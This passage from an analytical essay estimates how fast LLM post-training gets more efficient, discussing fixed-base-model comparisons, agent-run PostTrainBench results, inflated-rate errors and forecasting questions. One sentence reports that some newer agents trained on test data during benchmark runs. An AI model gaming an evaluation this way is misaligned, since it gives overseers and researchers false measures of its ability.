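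The estimate is also an average for early 2018 to May 2024, not a measurement of the current rate. A gain of 3x a year compounds to about 1,000-fold over that period. Most of the individual gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated were above 5x and many were above 20x, so a few of them could produce a 1,000-fold gain if they multiply fully, but nobody has shown that they do. MacAskill and Moorhouse are themselves cautious, noting that nearly all the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' review date from 2022 and 2023, and later calling the threefold gain "purported".

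The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* repeats the footnote unchanged. The July 2026 version illustrates normal progress with a 3x increase in compute and a 3x improvement in algorithms, but includes no separate factor for post-training.

The threefold figure is a guess about how quickly the best models gain ability from everything that happens after pretraining. It doesn't measure the compute or human work needed to make a chat assistant of fixed quality, so a forecaster should not use it to estimate either.

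### Building a series on one base model

A usable series would come from running recipes of different years on one base model:

1. **Fix the exact base checkpoint.** Two versions of the "same" model can respond differently to fine-tuning. In Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks after instruction tuning than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion.
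2. **Choose recipes by date,** and let each use only the teachers and judges that existed then. A 2022 recipe that learns from GPT-4 is not a 2022 recipe.
3. **Give every recipe the same tuning budget.** Otherwise the newest recipe will probably get the most attention.
4. **Set the target** at the quality the oldest recipe reaches on this base model, in both preference and accuracy.
5. **Run each recipe at several sizes,** such as an eighth, a quarter, half and all of its data, and find where it crosses the target.
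6. **Record FLOP, direct human hours and inherited human input** separately, because the three can move in different directions.

Suppose the oldest recipe, from early 2022, takes 800 hours of human work (all numbers in this example are invented). A recipe from mid-2024 wins 46% of comparisons with it after 100 hours and 54% after 400. On a logarithmic scale, the even point is halfway between, at 200 hours. The gain is therefore fourfold over 30 months, and the yearly rate is

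$$g = G^{12/m} = 4^{12/30} \approx 1.74$$

where $m$ is the number of months between the recipes. Dividing 4 by 2.5 years would give 1.6, which is wrong because gains compound. A rate of 1.74x a year means that the hours needed halve every 15 months.

If measurement error makes the win rates uncertain by 2 points, the even point could be anywhere from about 140 to 280 hours. That puts the gain between 2.8 and 5.7, and the yearly rate between 1.5x and 2.0x. Reducing the error to 2 points takes roughly 2,400 votes for each win rate.

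Two recipes also cannot show whether progress is slowing.

| Recipe | Hours needed | Gain since early 2022 | Average rate since early 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 800 | 1 | – |
| Mid-2023 | 400 | 2 | 1.59x a year |
| Mid-2024 | 200 | 4 | 1.74x a year |
| Early 2026 | 160 | 5 | 1.50x a year |

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all four values gives an improvement of 1.52x a year. But over the last 18 months the improvement was only 1.16x a year, much less than a forecaster using only data up to mid-2024 would have expected. With so few points, it is better to publish the whole series than a single rate.

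The procedure should also run on a second base model of a different size or age. Developers adjust recipes to the base models available at the time, so a new recipe may look better on a new base model than on an old one.

### Comparisons that come close

Some experiments already hold the base model fixed, and their results can be converted into rough rates. In the table, PPO and offline RLHF date from InstructGPT in March 2022. DPO came about 15 months after InstructGPT, and Asghari and colleagues' online method came four years after InstructGPT.

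| Comparison | Resource | Gain | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against default PPO | Hours of running time | 8 | 5.3x a year |
| DPO against large-batch PPO | Hours of running time | 2.4 | 2.0x a year |
| DPO against large-batch PPO | Estimated FLOP | 0.6 | 0.7x a year |
| Online RLHF with selected pairs against offline RLHF | Comparisons | 10 | 1.8x a year |
| The same, if selected pairs take twice as long to judge | Annotator hours | 5 | 1.5x a year |

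These yearly rates range from a loss to a gain of more than fivefold, and the first three come from a single paper. DPO reached lower quality than default PPO, so the first rate is not a proper efficiency gain. The start date is also debatable, because OpenAI had already used PPO with human comparisons of summaries in 2020. Counting from then lowers the second row from 2.0x to 1.4x a year.

The online method has the best-controlled test for human data, but the judges were simulated. I would use 1.5x to 1.8x a year as a starting guess for comparison feedback only, with low confidence. For rich feedback, there is no rate to convert to a yearly one. In the one test at nearly equal annotator time, marked passages had a 53% win rate, which was compatible with no gain.

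Successive open recipes also come close to providing the comparison needed, but the Tülu series changed its base model from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 between its second and third versions. Ivison and colleagues trained the same Llama 2 model separately on Tülu 2's data and on a newer selection of equal size. Their comparison shows how much quality improved with the amount of data fixed, but a yearly rate requires measuring how much less data is needed to reach the same quality.

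PostTrainBench has the same limitation, although it fixes the conditions more strictly. Researchers at the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and Thoughtful Lab built it to test whether AI agents can post-train a language model. Each agent gets a small base model, a benchmark to improve and ten hours on one H100, enough for at most about $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP at 40% utilisation. According to *ImportAI 449*, each agent has to build the whole training pipeline from scratch, without help, and agents can post-train a model, but not as well as people can.

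Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, analysed 1,338 of these runs, covering four base models and seven benchmarks. They also ran their own tests on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, with ten hours on four A800 chips. The table shows each agent's average scores over three runs.

| Model | GSM8K, school maths | HumanEval, programming | AIME 2025, competition maths |
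|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.8% | 5.5% | 0% |
| After post-training by GPT-5.2 in Codex CLI | 43.4% | 13.4% | 0% |
| After post-training by Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 64.7% | 32.0% | 3.3% |
| The developer's own assistant | 88.7% | 66.5% | 33.3% |

If next year's agents score higher, the reason might be a better fine-tuning method or fewer bugs. A ranking of agents also partly reflects their first choices of method, which they rarely change. In the 1,338 runs, Claude Code usually began with full fine-tuning, and Codex CLI with LoRA or similar methods. Agents changed their training algorithm, data source or stages in only 74 of 3,557 steps (2.1%) from one training run to the next.

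Scores also vary between runs. The HumanEval score for Claude Opus 4.6 had a standard deviation of 10 points over three runs, so a 15-point gap between two such agents could be noise. Lim and colleagues chose Opus 4.6 over the newer Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 because the newer models had results that varied too much or trained on test data. A series that included contaminated runs would show a large gain where there was none.

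Such agents could still make the fixed-base procedure much cheaper. Lim and colleagues found that agents reliably carry out a chosen strategy but rarely reconsider it, which is a serious weakness for research but hardly matters for rerunning a published recipe. One agent could run the 2022, 2024 and 2026 recipes on the same base model, while people check for contamination and judge the finished assistants.

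### Errors that inflate the rate

A yearly rate overstates progress in fine-tuning if it includes gains from a better base model. Suppose a 2022 recipe on a 2022 base model needs 800 hours, and a recipe 30 months newer on a newer base model needs 50. The total gain is 16-fold, or 3.0x a year. If the old recipe needs only 200 hours on the new base model, the fine-tuning method accounts for a factor of 4, or 1.74x a year, and pretraining accounts for the other factor of 4.

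Multiplying the gains from two methods can overstate their combined gain when both save many of the same labels. Suppose a job has 1,000 labels. Selecting pairs carefully makes 600 of them unnecessary, and so does using an AI judge, so each method alone gives a 2.5-fold gain. Multiplying these gives 6.25. But if 500 of the unnecessary labels are the same, the two methods together save 700, and the true gain is about 3.3. Davidson and colleagues suspect that enhancements for the same task have such diminishing returns, but they found too few studies of combinations to measure the effect.

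Weak baselines can exaggerate a new method's advantage. Better tuning of PPO cut DPO's advantage from eightfold to 2.4-fold. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against offline RLHF, although Meta had already used five rounds of preference training for Llama 2 in 2023. The saving would probably be smaller against a recipe with five rounds. The old method in a series should be the best version in use at the time.

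**Some gains hold only at certain scales.** *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured progress in pretraining depends on scale, and that small models have improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. Most of the gain it could explain came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute.

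Gains from fine-tuning may also grow or shrink with model size. Hou and colleagues found that RLHF helped a 200-billion-parameter policy less than a 9-billion-parameter one. If an early study tests a method on a small model and a later study tests the same method on a large one, the difference can look like progress or decline over time. The projected 1,000-fold saving in comparisons is also risky because it extrapolates a gain far beyond the amounts of data anyone tested.

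### Writing a forecast that can be resolved

*End of pre-training era for language models*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, shows how a clear-sounding question can go wrong. It asked whether a language model would "fine-tune for more FLOPs than it is pre-trained for, before 2026".

The model had to date from after 2022 and outperform the best model of a year earlier on a test of text prediction. Fine-tuning included all reinforcement learning, training on synthetic data, and any supervised learning deliberately added after general pretraining. Training on images together with text counted as pretraining by default. If the answer was unclear, the question's creator would wait a year, and if it was still unclear, the question would resolve as N/A, which cancels the trades.

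The deadline passed without an answer because the question depended on numbers that developers don't have to publish. In January 2026 the creator reopened it until the end of the year, offering to resolve it earlier if someone produced the FLOP figures for a 2025 run. One commenter suggested xAI's Grok 4 as perhaps the strongest candidate, because a published figure suggested more post-training than pretraining, but called this "pretty weak evidence".

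Traders on Manifold had been just as unsure, putting the probability at 44% in September 2025 and 42% in December. By late March 2026 it had fallen to 37%, with the question still unresolved. Traders get their money back if the question resolves as N/A, so the 37% is closer to the chance of a yes if someone finds the numbers needed to resolve it than to the chance that the event happened.

Even detailed disclosures might not have been enough to calculate FLOP. One trader on Manifold estimated in 2024 that Llama 3.1 used about 100 billion tokens in post-training, but converting that to FLOP would require knowing how much generation and scoring the post-training involved. Converting reported GPU-hours would require knowing the utilisation in each stage.

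A yes would also be weak evidence about efficiency, because fine-tuning compute, like spending, can grow whether the cost of reaching a fixed quality is rising or falling. Reinforcement learning can use a great deal of compute to teach a model a little. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that it makes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information available per hour of training than pretraining does.

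A better question would use open models, so that anyone could run the test. For example: "By 30 November 2028, will a public report describe a recipe that starts from the base model Llama 3.1 8B and matches Tülu 3 8B with at most a quarter of its post-training FLOP?" The Allen Institute for AI released that assistant in November 2024, so a yes would mean a rate of at least 1.41x a year. The question needs several rules:

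- **Matching** means winning at least 50% of comparisons on 1,000 unseen prompts, corrected for length, with two judges from different developers. Accuracy on a named test must also be no more than one point lower.
- **The FLOP count** includes generation, scoring and any teacher's work during training, for both recipes.
- **Teachers** must be models that were available in November 2024, and Tülu 3 itself is not allowed. Otherwise a laboratory could win by copying the finished assistant.
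- **No report by the deadline means no.** This avoids an N/A, but forecasters then have to allow for the chance that nobody runs the test.

Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that the rate is between 1.1x and 2.0x a year, with the uncertainty symmetric on a logarithmic scale. The middle of that range is 1.48x, which gives a 4.8-fold gain over four years. The chance of at least a fourfold gain is about 60%. If there is a 30% chance that someone will publish a suitable test, the chance of a yes is $0.6 \times 0.3 = 18\%$. Paying a research group in advance to run the test would bring the forecast much closer to the chance of the gain itself, which is what people care about.

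### What to watch for

The thresholds below are judgement calls. I made them large enough that noise or a badly tuned baseline would be unlikely to explain a result that meets them.

| Claim | Observation and threshold | Confidence in a continuing trend | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less compute | Recipes two years apart, on one base checkpoint: the newer needs half the FLOP or less for equal preference and accuracy | Raise | It measures the claim directly and rules out credit for a better base model |
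| Less compute | On-policy distillation matches an RLHF-trained chat assistant with half the FLOP or less, including a share of the teacher's training | Raise | The large published savings are mostly on maths and science, and leave out the teacher |
| Less compute | Independent tuning of the old method removes more than half of a reported gain, in at least two of three replications | Lower | Earlier gains may also have come from weak baselines |
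| Less compute | The gain at 70 billion parameters is less than half the gain at 8 billion | Lower | Savings on small models would then be a poor guide to leading assistants |
| Less human data | With real annotators, selected pairs need a third of the paid hours that randomly chosen online pairs need, at equal accuracy | Raise | The tenfold result used simulated judges and counted comparisons, not hours |
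| Less human data | A judge trained on a tenth of the human labels produces assistants within 2 points of win rate | Raise | The inherited need for human data would be falling, not just the direct need |
| Less human data | Over 2,400 human votes, an assistant trained on AI labels wins less than 45% against one trained on human labels | Lower | AI judges would be missing something that people still have to supply |
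| Less human data | The saving from selected pairs is no larger at 50,000 labels than at 20,000 | Lower | The projected growth in the saving would have failed its first cheap test |
| Richer feedback | At equal paid hours, the assistant trained on criticism wins at least 53% of 2,200 or more votes, with no loss of accuracy | Raise | No study has yet tested this on chat with human feedback |
| Richer feedback | 250 hours of criticism match 500 hours of well-chosen comparisons, in two separate studies | Raise | A twofold gain would survive moderate differences in pay and skill |
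| Richer feedback | Criticism written by a model does as well as human criticism, within 2 points of win rate | Lower | The gain would not come from better use of people's time |
| Richer feedback | Criticism beats comparisons collected in advance but wins 50% or less against comparisons collected online | Lower | Developers could get the same benefit by choosing pairs more carefully |
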